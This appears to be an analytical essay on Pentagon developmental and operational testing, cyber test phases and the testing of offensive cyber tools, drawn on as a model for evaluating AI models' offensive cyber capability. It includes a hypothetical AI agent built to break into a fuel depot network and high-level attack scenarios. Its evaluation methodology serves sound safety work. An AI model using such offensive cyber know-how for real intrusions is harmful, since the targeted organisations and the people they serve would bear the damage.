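# Developmental and operational testing as a model for evaluating the offensive cyber capability of AI

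## What developmental and operational testing are

The US Department of Defense, which now issues its documents as the Department of War, tests the weapons, vehicles and software it buys in two ways. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are working on a system. It measures their progress, finds faults and checks whether the fixes work. In operational testing, which comes later, testers independent of the developer give a finished or nearly finished system to ordinary military users to see what it does under realistic conditions and against a realistic opponent. The official abbreviations are DT&E and OT&E. The E stands for evaluation, the judgement drawn from the test data.

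The split between developmental and operational testing is also relevant to how AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits now measure AI models' ability to break into computer systems. Their tests vary a great deal in who runs them and how closely they resemble a real attack. The Pentagon has had written rules on both points for decades.

### The two definitions

Congress defined operational testing in section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* as a field test of a weapon, a piece of equipment or a munition "under realistic combat conditions", to determine whether the item is effective and suitable for use in combat by typical military users. The definition also includes evaluating the results. The Department of Defense's current policy, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), defines effectiveness as the degree to which a unit equipped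 with the system can carry out its missions. Suitability is the degree to which the unit can keep the system working in the field, which includes reliability, maintenance, safety, manuals and training. For example, a missile that hits every target but often breaks down could rate high on effectiveness and low on suitability.

Definitions of developmental testing vary more. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) defines it narrowly, as checking that the system meets all its specifications and certifying that it is ready for operational testing. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), the current manual for developmental cyber tests, lists wider purposes, including measuring progress, identifying problems, describing what the system can and cannot do, and managing risk. The Department also wants testers to reassess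 a system when new software is released, components change or new attack techniques appear, including after the system has entered service.

The main differences, as the Department sets them out in its 2024 policy and its 2026 manual, are these.

| | Developmental testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Developer, contractor, government or a third party | A military service's independent operational test agency; for major programmes, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the plan and reports on the result |
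| Question asked | Does the system meet its specifications, and what is wrong with it? | Can a unit carry out its mission with the system and keep it working? |
| Test article (the exact thing under test) | Components, subsystems, prototypes, and systems whose design is still changing | The production system, or one representative of it |
| Surroundings | Laboratories, simulations and test ranges at first, more realistic settings where possible | The field, under realistic combat conditions |
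| Users | Engineers and test specialists, with representative operators where practicable | Trained, typical military users, including cyber defenders where relevant |
| Threat | Known vulnerabilities and representative attack techniques, often in cooperation with the system's own team | The threats that the system is likely to meet during its life, according to current intelligence |
| Faults found | Engineers fix them and testers test again | Testers report them to decision-makers; follow-on testing may check the fixes |
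| Decision served | Design changes, technical readiness, entry into operational testing | Full-rate production or fielding |

A single event can serve both purposes. In integrated testing, developmental and operational testers plan the event together and share the data, but each group evaluates it independently. This saves money and time but carries some risk. The Defense Acquisition University's *Operational Testing* reproduces rules from 2020 in which the Department warned that programmes are more likely to miss a significant problem if they combine their testing with training or exercises.

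### What Congress required

Section 139 places operational testing under a Director, a civilian whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. The President may remove the Director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The Director and staff are independent of all officials responsible for acquisition (developing and buying systems), and the Director may give views directly to the Secretary without anyone's approval. Congress also barred the Department from giving the Director any responsibility for developmental testing other than advising on it.

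These provisions make most sense as a response to a conflict of interest. A programme manager is responsible for a system's cost, schedule and performance. A poor test result just before production threatens all three, so the manager has reason to prefer an easy test or a generous interpretation of a hard one. The Director has no schedule to protect and so lacks that incentive. The bar on developmental work fits the same reasoning, because a tester who had spent years helping to repair a design would later be evaluating some of their own work.

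Section 4171 of the U.S. Code, first enacted in 1989 under another number, bars a major weapon programme from going beyond low-rate initial production, the limited first run of a new system, until initial operational testing is complete. Before the test starts, the Director must approve the plan in writing, including its funding, and decide how many units the Department must procure for it. Afterwards the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the units are effective and suitable for combat. The defence committees of Congress receive the same report as the Secretary, along with any comments the Secretary adds. The Department may make its final decision on larger production only after the committees have received the report.

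The Department has to wait for the Director's report before making the production decision, but section 4171 does not require the report to be favourable. The Department can also put a system into operation before that decision, in which case the Director only has to report as soon as practicable.

The limits on contractors are stricter. Employees of the system's contractor may take part in conducting the initial operational test only to the extent that the Secretary plans for them to operate, maintain or support the system in combat. A contractor that helped to develop, produce or test the system may not help to set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance, unless it only tested the system for the federal government. The Director may not hire advisers who worked on the system without granting a written waiver, which the Department's Inspector General reviews. An assessment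 based only on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not satisfy the requirement for an initial operational test.

The exception for contractor staff allows a company mechanic to take part in the test if the mechanic will also be in the war zone. Congress gave up a little independence for more realism, because leaving the mechanic out would make the test less like the war.

### Who runs a developmental test

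The Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), the instruction for the military's own offensive cyber tools, lists the system developer, the contractor and the government as possible developmental testers. A common simplification is that the developer runs developmental tests and outsiders run operational ones. AcqNotes' *Development Test and Evaluation*, a page on an unofficial reference site, comes close to this when it describes developmental testing as "normally conducted by the contractor".

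The armed services had government developmental testers long before that. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Test & Evaluation Management Guide* (2016), the Navy's systems commands, which are government bodies, did developmental testing on the aircraft and ships in their charge. The Army's Test and Evaluation Command was both the government developmental tester for most Army systems and the service's independent operational test agency, so knowing who employed the testers was not enough to tell which kind of test they were running.

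The Department of Defense's 2024 operational policy treats contractor testing as separate from developmental testing, but the 2026 cyber manual classifies both contractor and government tests as developmental. Under either classification, a test does not become operational just because an outside tester is involved.

The Department of War's cyber manual requires developmental test teams to be "independent of the system development", and it requires at least government observers at all contractor cyber developmental tests. But a team may come from the government, the developer, a third party or a mixture, so a separate group within the developer's own company could apparently qualify. This is a much weaker requirement than the Director's independence from the entire acquisition side of the Pentagon.

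Realism does not cleanly separate the two kinds of test either. Cyber developmental testers are supposed to use the attack techniques of likely adversaries, work with representative operators and defenders where practicable, and get access to real vehicles or aircraft in a configuration as close to operational as possible. In guidance on how people and systems work together, the Department of Defense (2023) likewise calls for developmental tests in which actual operators run end-to-end scenarios, though in a controlled environment. Developmental tests use realistic conditions to reveal problems while a redesign is still cheap.

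Operational testers sometimes do quite unrealistic work. In a major programme, the independent agency may make an early operational assessment from design documents, simulations and other people's test data. This can warn a manager of problems, but an assessment based only on such material cannot meet the legal condition for going beyond low-rate production.

Independence and realism are therefore separate dimensions, and a test can have either one without the other.

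| | Controlled or partial conditions | Operationally representative conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester belongs to the developer** | Company engineers test a component on a bench | The company runs a full scenario with actual operators and a realistic attacker |
| **Tester is independent of the developer** | A government laboratory tests a prototype; an operational test agency assesses a design on paper | An operational test agency tests the finished system in the field with typical users |

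The Department of War uses "operationally representative" to describe a system, threat, target or environment like those of real operations. A test may be representative in some of these respects but not others, such as when it uses a real attacker's methods on a network that no real organisation would run. Independence also varies by degree, from a separate team in the same company to a Director who reports to Congress. The grid is therefore only a rough first sorting. An operational test in the legal sense can belong only in the lower right-hand cell, but a developmental test can fall there too, for example when government testers mount a realistic attack on a system whose engineers are waiting for a list of faults. The Department says explicitly that such work does not replace operational testing.

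### One radio, two kinds of test

Suppose the Army orders a new handheld radio. The contract specifies a clear voice link at five kilometres and a battery life of twelve hours. Company engineers begin with circuit boards on a bench. Government testers then take prototypes to a laboratory, heat them, freeze them and measure their range. A government cyber team discovers that the radio accepts software updates without checking where they came from. The company adds a check, and the team's next attack fails. Later, a few soldiers try the prototypes on a closed course. They keep pressing one button by accident, so the company moves it.

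All of this is developmental testing, although most of the testers came from outside the company. Before operational testing, officials hold a readiness review. Under the 2020 rules that the Defense Acquisition University reproduces, they consider the developmental test results, whether known technical risks have been eliminated or reduced, and the entry criteria.

An infantry company then trains on radios from the production line and takes them out for a week of simulated fighting. An opposing force jams the frequencies and tries to listen in. The soldiers have the manuals and helpdesk they will have in service, and the manufacturer's technicians stay away unless the Army plans to deploy them in wartime. The radio still reaches five kilometres, but it takes four minutes to reconnect in secure mode after each burst of jamming, and by the third day the platoon leaders have switched off the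 encryption.

The contract had no requirement for reconnection time, so the radio would have passed a check against its specifications. The operational testers report that the company could not keep its communications secret under jamming, which is a finding about the unit and its mission. The manufacturer can now shorten the delay, and testers can check in a follow-on test whether soldiers then leave the encryption on.

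### Terms from AI testing

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of military systems that contain AI. Measuring what a commercial AI model could do to somebody else's network is a different task and has its own vocabulary.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It becomes an agent when software connects it to tools and lets it work in a loop, where it issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next one, sometimes for hours. Many cyber tests of models are capture-the-flag exercises, which human security specialists also use for training and competition. The organiser hides a short string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable program or machine, and a participant proves they have broken in by producing the flag.

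A cyber range is an isolated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defences. The Department of War offers its own testers the National Cyber Range Complex, a set of closed, reconfigurable environments at several sites in the United States. A range can simulate a whole company, which is more realistic than a single puzzle, but it does not reproduce field conditions by itself. In its cyber manual, the Department treats a closed range as equivalent to any other developmental test environment.

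Elicitation is testers' use of tools, prompts, additional training and computing to bring out the most a model can do. Safeguards are the refusal training, misuse filters, account checks and access limits that restrict a user's access to the model's full capability. Both change the result, so for AI the test article is the model version together with its tools, prompts, computing budget and safeguards. A model that a tester runs for a week with its filters off is a different test article from the product that a subscriber opens in a browser, even if the two have the same name.

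## The six phases of defence cyber testing and the move to earlier testing

The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2020) divides cyber testing into six phases, the first four developmental and the last two operational. The Department first issued the guidebook in 2015, rewrote it in 2018 and amended it in 2020. All six phases cover systems that somebody may attack, from aircraft to accounting software. The Department tests its own attack tools under a separate instruction.

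Officials use the results to decide on a series of approvals. Approval at milestone A allows work on prototypes, milestone B allows full development, and milestone C allows low-rate production. A system also needs an authorization to operate, in which an official accepts the risk of connecting it to the Department's networks and using it there.

| Phase | Main inputs | Activity | Output | Decisions informed |
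|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand the requirements | Requirements documents, plans for the system's use, threat reports | Collect stated and implied security requirements and check that they are testable | List of requirements, test strategy, wording for contracts | Milestone A; prototype and development contracts |
| 2. Characterise the attack surface | Phase 1 list, design documents, data-flow diagrams, intelligence | Find the ways in, trace each to the missions it could harm, rank them | Ranked attack-surface report, attack scenarios | Design reviews; development contract |
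| 3. Cooperative vulnerability identification | Phase 2 report, contractor's test results | Look for known weaknesses with the developers' help, fix them, retest | Reports on weaknesses fixed and remaining | Critical design review; readiness for phase 4; authorizations |
| 4. Adversarial developmental testing | Stable version of the system, earlier results, threat assessment | Attack the system as an enemy would, in a representative environment | Report on successful attacks and their effect on missions | Milestone C; authorization to operate; readiness for operational testing |
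| 5. Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment | Production-representative system, all developmental results | Operational testers openly examine the system in its working surroundings | Report on vulnerabilities, which also prepares phase 6 | Milestone C; low-rate production; deployment |
| 6. Adversarial assessment | Phase 5 report, trained operators, agreed rules for the attack | Attack a unit while it carries out its mission | Operational evaluation | Full-rate production or full deployment |

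Phases 1 and 2 consist of analysis and planning. Programmes short of time may run them in parallel, but the Department tells them not to skip either. Programmes repeat both before each later phase, and again when the design, the threat or the place of use changes. Phases 3 and 4 run as a loop in which testers find a fault, engineers fix it and testers verify the fix.

### One navigation system through all six phases

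The Department of Defense illustrates phase 2 with an imaginary mobile navigation system. It has a GPS receiver, a network switch, a radio transmitter, a unit that tags data with locations, and modules that decrypt, process, store and encrypt data. The same system can illustrate the other phases, although the faults and results below are hypothetical.

In phase 1, the programme's chief developmental tester sets up a working group of engineers, intelligence specialists, military operators, the contractor and people from the operational test agency. The group identifies which security standards the system must meet, how well it must survive an attack, and how quickly it must restore its functions afterwards. Some requirements are only implied. The documents for the navigation system might include a requirement for encrypted position data but nothing about what should happen when a soldier plugs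 in an infected maintenance laptop. The group has to work that out from how units will use the system. Anything it misses will be left out of the contract, and the Department warns that "the contractor will build and test to the requirements only".

The group also drafts a test strategy, which sets out who will test each part, where and when, and how they will confirm repairs.

Phase 2 starts from a list of every point where an attacker could enter the system or take information out. The list includes the receiver's antenna, fibre connection and serial port, the removable media that the storage module accepts, and the website through which suppliers deliver new firmware (the software built into a device). It also includes maintenance ports, even though nobody uses them in normal operation, and security controls, because a control can itself give an attacker a way in.

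The group then traces each entry point to the missions that depend on it. One recommended method is a tabletop exercise in which specialists play the attacker on paper, working through how they would prepare, gain access, spread through the system and cause harm. If they conclude, for example, that the worst route is a tampered firmware update because it could feed false positions to every vehicle, that route goes to the top of the ranking and becomes a scenario for later tests.

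Phase 3 begins in the contractor's laboratory as soon as there are components to test. It is cooperative because the testers have the design documents and the access they need. They search for known weaknesses and then try to exploit them, sometimes combining several to get further than any one of them would allow. On the navigation system, they find that the receiver installs firmware without checking its digital signature. The contractor adds the check and the testers try again. Once the contractor has delivered the whole system, government testers run their own tests.

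The people who will defend the system also learn from this phase. They know when each attack is coming, so they can see what it looks like on their monitors and adjust their alarms. In an unannounced attack, they would first have to decide whether they were seeing an intruder, a maintenance problem or a harmless anomaly.

In phase 4 the testers stop telling the defenders what to expect and adopt the methods of a likely enemy. They want to find unknown weaknesses and learn what an attacker could do to the mission. They usually need a cyber range or a similar closed environment, where they can corrupt the system and quickly restore it for another attempt. If the system is difficult to restore, the attack needs stricter rules, which make the test less thorough.

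The Department of Defense describes a mission that needs navigation data within 30 minutes of its start. The testers corrupt the stored maps, and the operators need 50 minutes to recover them. The contractor rewrites the recovery procedure, and they repeat the test. The Department wants the contractor to go through such an attack before delivery, with government testers taking part, and at least one such attack to take place before milestone C.

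The operational test agency takes over in phase 5, when the system must represent the production version. Soldiers operate it, and the surrounding network includes the layers of defence it will have in service. The programme needs the Director's approval to depart from any of these conditions. Testers scan and probe the system, inspect its physical protection and interview the staff. They find that the crews of one unit share an administrator password because logging in separately takes too long on the move.

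Phase 5 has to come early enough for the programme to fix the problems found, but late enough that the findings still apply to the system the unit takes into phase 6. It need not be a single event, since testers also use data from all earlier phases. In the 2014 memo behind phases 5 and 6, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, 2014) also said that findings from phase 5, the cooperative phase, can replace the reconnaissance an enemy would carry out before attacking.

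In Phase 6, a red team, which imitates an enemy's methods, attacks a working unit and tries to get in from outside, from nearby and as an insider. If the test touches the Department's live networks, the team needs certification from the National Security Agency and accreditation from U.S. Cyber Command. Suppose the unit never changed its password habit, and the red team logs in and shifts every reported position by 400 metres. The drivers notice only when they arrive at the wrong bridge. The test agency records how long the deception lasted, whether the defenders detected it and whether the unit completed its mission. These results go into the evaluation that officials read before approving full-rate production.

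Phases 5 and 6 thus repeat the pattern of phases 3 and 4, with a cooperative search followed by an attack. The attacks in phases 4 and 6 might look the same on the attackers' screens, but in phase 4 engineers can change a setting between runs to see whether it helps, while in phase 6 testers measure how an attack affects a unit using the system as it stands. The programme office still helps to design the phase 6 event, and the Department explains that "adversarial" describes only the focus of the assessment.

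### What moves earlier

The expression "shift left" refers to a project timeline that starts on the left and ends with delivery on the right. In slides on the history of defence cyber testing published by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, 2021), Sarah Standard counts the Department's first guidebook among the "shift left" guidance of 2015.

Much of the move to earlier testing consists of analysis. Phase 2 ideally starts before milestone B, when the system is still largely a set of drawings and engineers can remove a dangerous port by leaving it out of the next version. The Department of Defense also wants contractors to test earlier, under contracts that cover cooperative and adversarial tests of prototypes, then of components, and finally of the whole system before the government takes delivery. The 2020 amendment was made partly to add suggested contract language for these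 tests.

The Department also wants programmes to bring in operational testers, along with red teams, shortly after a programme begins. The testers can then learn how an attacker might get into the system, and can warn the other testers if a planned event will not produce the data that operational testing needs. However, under the guidebook, they join phases 1 and 2 "when funded by the Program Office", so their early involvement depends on money from the office whose system they will later judge. The office does not control their final report, but a manager short of money could easily cut this funding.

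The Department of War's 2026 manual moved the starting point even earlier. A programme manager must set up the cyber working group when research or a project begins, or before the first request for proposals. The manual also covers prototypes and new technology that are not yet part of an acquisition programme, if they may eventually connect to the Department's systems.

The final operational test is not moved earlier, because developmental testing cannot replace it under the rules and because most of what it needs, including production-representative equipment and trained crews, does not exist at milestone B. In the example, a test at milestone B could not have found the crews' habit of sharing a password, because they did not yet have a system to log in to.

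### When developmental results count as operational evidence

Operational testers do not have to repeat everything developmental testers have done. According to the Department of Defense, before they use developmental data they must consider whether the system was representative of production and whether the conditions were operationally representative "in the context of the question that the test is attempting to resolve".

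The same test event may provide good evidence for one question but not for another. Suppose that in phase 4 the contractor's engineers operated the navigation system, with its final hardware and software, on a cyber range. The receiver rejected unsigned firmware. An operational tester could reasonably accept that result because it does not depend on who operated the system. The engineers also restored the maps in 25 minutes, but this is poor evidence of how long a tired crew would take at night, so the agency would have to measure the restoration time again.

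An artificial environment can sometimes provide operational evidence that the real one cannot. Commanders may forbid testers to destroy data on a live network, but on a range testers can destroy the data and observe how the system tries to recover. The agency must first accredit the range, which means formally accepting it as adequate for this use.

Under the Department of War manual, the teams in an integrated government test also write separate objectives for the developmental and operational parts, and the appropriate authority for each part approves them. The two groups evaluate the results independently, which helps keep a developmental team's optimistic interpretation from entering the operational report unexamined. However, both groups rely on the same measurements, so neither will find an intrusion in the data if the range's sensors failed to record it.

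Earlier test results matter more when software is updated often, because an agency can hardly run a full operational test of every release. In 2014, DOT&E told agencies to use previous tests, known vulnerabilities and developmental data to assess the risk of each delivery, and then to propose how much testing the delivery needed. Developmental data can therefore justify a smaller operational test.

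The Department of Defense (2025) took the same direction in a guidebook on DevSecOps, a way of working in which development, security and operations staff release software in a continuous cycle. The guidebook describes testing as a single continuum in which developmental tests take place under operationally relevant conditions and so support the later evaluation, which remains independent.

### What has become of the six phases

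The numbered phases are being dropped, at least in developmental testing. In slides on future cyber testing, the Department of Defense (2023) mapped a new process onto the existing six phases. Testers would collect data from all suitable events, including automated and continuous tests, and hold dedicated events only when they needed more data. In a webinar notice, the Defense Acquisition University (DAU) then announced that a new manual and guidebook would appear in spring 2024 and retire the phases, along with terms such as "cooperative vulnerability identification".

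The manual took effect in February 2026, almost two years after the date given in the notice. In it, the Department of War replaces the numbered phases with a repeating cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting. The methods are largely unchanged. Working groups still map the attack surface and rank the risks, and testers still use cooperative and adversarial techniques in a loop of testing and fixing. Testers may now combine the two in one event, which practitioners call purple teaming, as long as they keep the cooperative work from interfering with the attack.

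Operational testers have kept the old phase names longer. In its October 2025 handbook, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, OPTEVFOR (2025), still listed the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment and the adversarial assessment as the two parts of test execution. Knowing the phases therefore still helps in reading current documents, but a developmental programme starting today would plan its tests around the newer cycle.

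The 2026 manual also gives contractors more commercial reason to look for dangerous vulnerabilities early. Before government developmental testing begins, an acceptance test checks whether the delivered product meets its specified cyber requirements. If the product has dangerous vulnerabilities, the test team can recommend returning it to the contractor, and the programme manager decides whether to do so.

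### Whether earlier testing pays

The usual argument for early testing is that changing a drawing costs little, while making the same change after production has started may require a redesign, another round of tests and a visit to every unit that has received the system. The Department of Defense supports this argument with accounts from several unnamed programmes.

One programme held a comprehensive phase 3 test a few months before its planned phase 4 attack. Staff believed they were nearly ready to submit their papers for authorization, and initial operational testing was due the following year. The test uncovered vulnerabilities that earlier checks of security controls and configuration had missed. The manager considered them too risky to leave and postponed phase 4 while the developers corrected the design. The developer found that making the same corrections after initial operational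 testing, when units would already have been receiving the system, would have cost "significantly more" than the delay. The responsible official would also have refused the authorization if the corrections had waited until then.

The Department gives neither figure. The estimate came from the developer, and no one checked it by delaying the repairs. The comparison is also narrower than the general claim, because it covers only repairs made before and after operational testing. It does not show how much a manager should spend on testing at milestone A rather than milestone C. The Department was also choosing examples for a guidebook that recommends the method, so it was unlikely to include a programme whose early tests had found nothing useful. It is quite plausible that late repairs cost more, but this example cannot establish how much more.

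In another account, a programme held a tabletop exercise and identified 22 attack routes that scanning tools could not have found: seven with a high impact on the mission, three of medium risk and twelve of low risk. These were only hypotheses, so the testers tried the high-risk routes on a cyber range. The programme then made early changes to deal with the routes it had verified, though the Department does not record how many there were. The exercise still helped the testers decide where to use their limited range time, even if some of the suspected routes did not work.

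A third programme returned to a cyber range several times and fixed its system between visits. Outside vulnerability teams compared the findings with those of a previous event and agreed that the programme was improving. This supports repeated testing more than early testing, since a single early visit could not have shown improvement.

Earlier testing also has drawbacks. Results go out of date as the design changes. A component that passed on its own may become vulnerable once engineers connect it to others, and a weakness that seemed minor can become serious when a neighbouring system changes. Early tests therefore add to later ones more often than they replace them, and both compete for the same scarce specialists and test ranges. Destructive tests also use up equipment, which may be hard to spare when few prototypes exist.

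Finding a fault early also has limited value if nobody fixes it. The Department of Defense expects programmes to deal with high-risk faults that would prevent a mission before operational testing begins, but it does not hold a system back for every unrepaired fault. The contract might not require the contractor to fix faults that government testers find, or the repair might need major engineering work. In those cases the programme has to find the money before the repair can be made.

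Operational testers may find a serious weakness late for different reasons. Perhaps nobody had looked for it, in which case earlier testing would probably have helped. Developmental testers may have reported it years before, and a manager may have accepted the risk. Or the weakness, like the shared password, may not have existed until a unit began using the system. Without the history of each weakness, a count of serious weaknesses found in operational testing cannot show how many of them earlier testing would have prevented.

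### Contracts that settled for authorization

According to Standard's slides for NDIA, contracts for developmental testing included cyber work after the 2015 guidance, but obtaining an authorization to operate became their focus and, she wrote in 2021, "remains so today". Her description of this work begins with vulnerability scanning.

Authorization follows the Risk Management Framework, the Department of Defense's process for choosing and checking security controls, such as password rules or encryption of stored data, and accepting the remaining risk. The Department considers this process necessary but insufficient. An assessor checks whether each planned control is in place and complies with the standard, but does not test how well the controls work together during an attack on a system in use. The assessment can also miss risks that come from how one part depends on another.

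A contract might stop at authorization because approval is a definite event that a manager can schedule and a contractor can deliver. Resilience under attack is much harder to specify, and a contractor who tests only what the contract requires has little reason to look for faults that would delay delivery. In the programme that postponed its phase 4 attack, for example, staff had completed checks for the authorization package and expected to submit it, but a few months before the planned attack the system still had vulnerabilities that the programme's manager thought too serious to leave unfixed.

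In the 2026 manual, the Department of War tries to make authorization depend on better testing. Cyber developmental testing must precede every authorization decision in a system's life, and the official who decides whether the system may operate must receive all current results. The authorization process may not replace the tests. Scans are one source of data, and the manual also calls for testers to attack the system with representative enemy techniques, intending to affect the mission. A contractor who wants authorization now has to get through those tests first, so the contract still needs to specify how demanding they will be.

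## How the Pentagon tests its own offensive cyber tools

Unlike the six-phase guidebook, Instruction 3600.03 covers the tools the Pentagon uses to attack other people's networks, expressly including tools that use AI. The current version, which took effect on July 15, 2026, sets the Department of War's rules for finding out what a piece of software can do to an opponent's computers. AI evaluators try to find out much the same thing, so the instruction is a closer precedent for their work than the guidebook.

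### Which tools the instruction covers

The Department calls these tools "cyberspace effects and enabling capabilities". Some degrade, disrupt or destroy something in a network, or manipulate it so that physical equipment stops working. Others gain access, collect information or prepare for a later attack. The instruction also covers the platforms from which teams plan and launch attacks, and any compiled or scripted code that uses decision logic, including logic based on AI or machine learning, to cause an attack effect. It does not cover the National Security Agency's signals intelligence tools.

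The Department expects to use AI in this work soon. Sutton (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that AI would let the Department automate lower-risk activities that its cyber specialists now do.

The Department excludes unmodified, publicly available software and hardware from the instruction. It also excludes tactics and techniques, even when they involve a tool that the instruction covers. An unmodified public chatbot used by a cyber team would therefore not seem to need testing, but a script the chatbot wrote to select machines and wipe their disks would. If a team downloaded an open model and trained it further on attack data, that modification should bring the model under the instruction too.

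The testing requirement is less clear when a team connects an unmodified commercial model to attack software. The Department tells the lead office in each service or agency to issue guidance on retesting when somebody turns an ordinary product into a cyber capability, or uses an outside tool in ways its original scope or test evidence doesn't cover. A lead office could probably demand a test on that basis.

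The exclusion removes the most important case for AI evaluators, the unmodified public model. This is the model most attackers can get, so its capability matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to release it.

### What testers examine

The Department lists about two dozen "test considerations" and wants both developmental and operational testing of every one that applies to a tool. It also marks where testers might observe each one, such as on networks the United States protects or networks an enemy controls.

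Five of the considerations are especially useful for comparison with AI. Suppose a military team wants an AI agent that can break into an enemy fuel depot's network and shut down the server that schedules deliveries.

| Consideration | Meaning | A question about the depot agent |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Whether the tool meets its specified performance requirements | How often does it shut down the server in the time allowed? |
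| Detectability | Whether somebody can discover, notice or identify the tool | Do the depot's defenders notice it before the server stops? |
| Collateral damage | Possible unintended harm to systems, people or organisations other than the target | Does it also cut off a hospital that orders heating oil through the same network? |
| Misuse | Wrong or improper use | Could an operator point it at the wrong network? |
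| Co-optability | The potential for somebody to take over or reuse the tool without authorization, and the effort this would need | Could the enemy capture the agent and use it against an American depot? |

This table takes its definition of performance from the Department of Defense's *Technical Assurance Standard (TAS) for Computer Network Attack (CNA) Capabilities* (2010), an earlier version of the instruction that the Department released with large parts blacked out. The 2026 version relies on an outside glossary to define the term. It defines misuse as "the wrong or improper use of something", which could mean an honest mistake, deliberate abuse or both.

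The metrics and standards for each consideration are in a separate guidebook on a restricted website, so outsiders can see what the Department tests, but not how often the depot agent would have to succeed or how much collateral damage would be too much.

### From the hazard assessment to the waiver

Testers must formally assess hazards and safety before they finish their test plan. They look for ways the tool might affect critical infrastructure or systems where a fault would have grave consequences, including nuclear weapons, the networks that command them and the power supplies they depend on. They then use the results to set the limits of the test. For the depot agent, testers might decide to copy the depot's network onto a closed cyber range and remove every connection to the internet. Assessing hazards first suits AI agents well, because an agent that chooses its own commands may reach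 systems its testers did not expect.

The lead office then adapts the list of considerations to the tool, mission, urgency and hazards, and approves the adapted list before testing begins. It must give detailed reasons for every consideration it drops, and testers must explain any applicable ones they could not test adequately.

Evaluators are supposed to consider the whole mission, including the tools that gain access and the platform that controls the attack. This can change the result considerably. If the depot agent shuts down the server in 90% of runs that start inside the network, but the access tool gets it inside only half the time, the full attack succeeds in about 45% of attempts, assuming the two steps are independent.

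Lethality testing of an offensive cyber tool includes its effect on the enemy system and on the mission that system supports, according to the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), a manual that testers are directed to follow under the instruction. Operational testers would therefore check whether fuel stopped leaving the depot. If the clerks went back to paper lists and the trucks left an hour late, the agent might have met its technical specification without producing the effect the commander wanted.

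The 2010 version required a new evaluation whenever any component of a tool changed. Developers and testers now review each change, including changes in the target's surroundings, and recommend whether to retest. They must state the recommendation in terms of risk to the mission, and the lead office decides. This is more practical for software that is updated often, but it leaves more room to decide that a change is too small to require a retest.

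A cyber tool can need retesting even if nobody has modified it, because the target may have changed. General Paul Nakasone, then head of U.S. Cyber Command, estimated in a 2019 interview that guided bombs might be good for five to fifteen years, but said his command's cyber capabilities "rarely last six months" (quoted in C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's weapon tester pushes for better assessments of offensive cyber tools*, 2021).

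Evaluators continue to test the tool after a team starts to use it, using data from real operations, much as AI developers monitor their models after release. They also record the conditions in which the tool would fail its mission, and they must be able to reach an independent judgement.

In an emergency, the head of a combatant command, which runs military operations in a region or field, may waive some test considerations, but never all, for operations under their own authority. For operations under Cyber Command's authority, they must apply to its commander for a waiver. The application covers the urgency, the operational risk of using the tool without the tests, any earlier testing and a legal review. They may request a waiver of unlimited length, but Cyber Command decides how long it lasts.

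In principle, a waiver only delays testing, because the lead office must still complete the missing tests and report on lessons and unintended consequences. The commander who requests the waiver also needs the tool. This is reasonable when the main risk is that the tool will fail, since the commander's own mission would suffer, but it is harder to defend when a hospital would bear the risk of collateral damage.

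### How thorough the testing has been

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has complained about tests of offensive cyber tools for years. *Cybersecurity*, a chapter of its annual report for fiscal year 2017, refers to a January 2017 memorandum about the tests' limited operational realism. Realistic tests were harder to fit in because the tools often had compressed schedules and did not follow the usual acquisition process.

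Three years later, DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal year 2020 reported that realistic testing of these tools was still "not as routine or rigorous as is needed" to give commanders confidence in them. The office had observed or assessed seven offensive cyber events that year. Some involved tactical devices for use against terrorists, and others involved advanced attacks designed for use against states. Testers needed better access to cyber experts and to intelligence about targets and their defences. Red teams needed training and tools to imitate the strongest adversaries, and there were too few test ranges for attacks sent by radio.

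The lack of intelligence is a particular problem for an operational test. Testers who do not know how the enemy depot defends its network have to guess, and if they build an easier target, the agent will succeed more often on the range than it would against the real depot.

The most recent evidence is about the suite of systems that Cyber Command plans to use for its operations. *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)*, DOT&E's fiscal year 2025 entry on the suite, reports that nobody ran an operational test of the whole suite that year and that there was too little data for even a preliminary judgement of its effectiveness. Individual components went into service after limited operational testing, which mostly examined how well they would withstand an attack.

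One of those components is the Joint Common Access Platform, which the Department of War gives in the instruction as an example of an attack platform. It went through several cyber resilience tests, which are valuable but, like the guidebook's tests of a system under attack, cannot show whether attacks launched from the platform succeed. The services' test agencies could not keep up with the constant software changes. Testing made some progress when DOT&E approved a test strategy for the architecture and Cyber Command gave it a lead operational test agency.

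All three reports predate the July 2026 instruction, so they cannot show how well the new rules work. However, the Department has had written standards for attack tools since at least 2005, and the shortages of experts and ranges arose while those standards were in force. Revising the standards again will not end these shortages without more money and people.

### What a buyer and a risk evaluator need to know

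The Department does most of this testing to assure commanders that a tool will work. In 2010 it defined technical assurance as the basis for confidence that an attack tool "will meet its technical objectives". In the 2026 instruction, it wants commanders to have "a consistent measurable degree of confidence" that a tool performs as designed and will meet the mission's needs.

Military planners want the same kind of information. DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program* explains that they use software to estimate the type and number of weapons they need for a desired effect. One of these programs, Cyber Operations Lethality and Effectiveness (COLE), estimates the effects of cyber attacks. To make good estimates, planners need to know what each weapon can reliably achieve.

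Someone assessing the risk from an AI model needs a different assurance: that the model cannot do more harm than its developer thinks. The consequences of overrating and underrating are also reversed. A commander who overrates the depot agent may send it on a mission that fails, while one who underrates it leaves a useful tool unused. For a company about to release a model, underrating it is the more dangerous mistake, because the company may choose safeguards that are too weak. Overrating it leads to delay and unnecessary restrictions.

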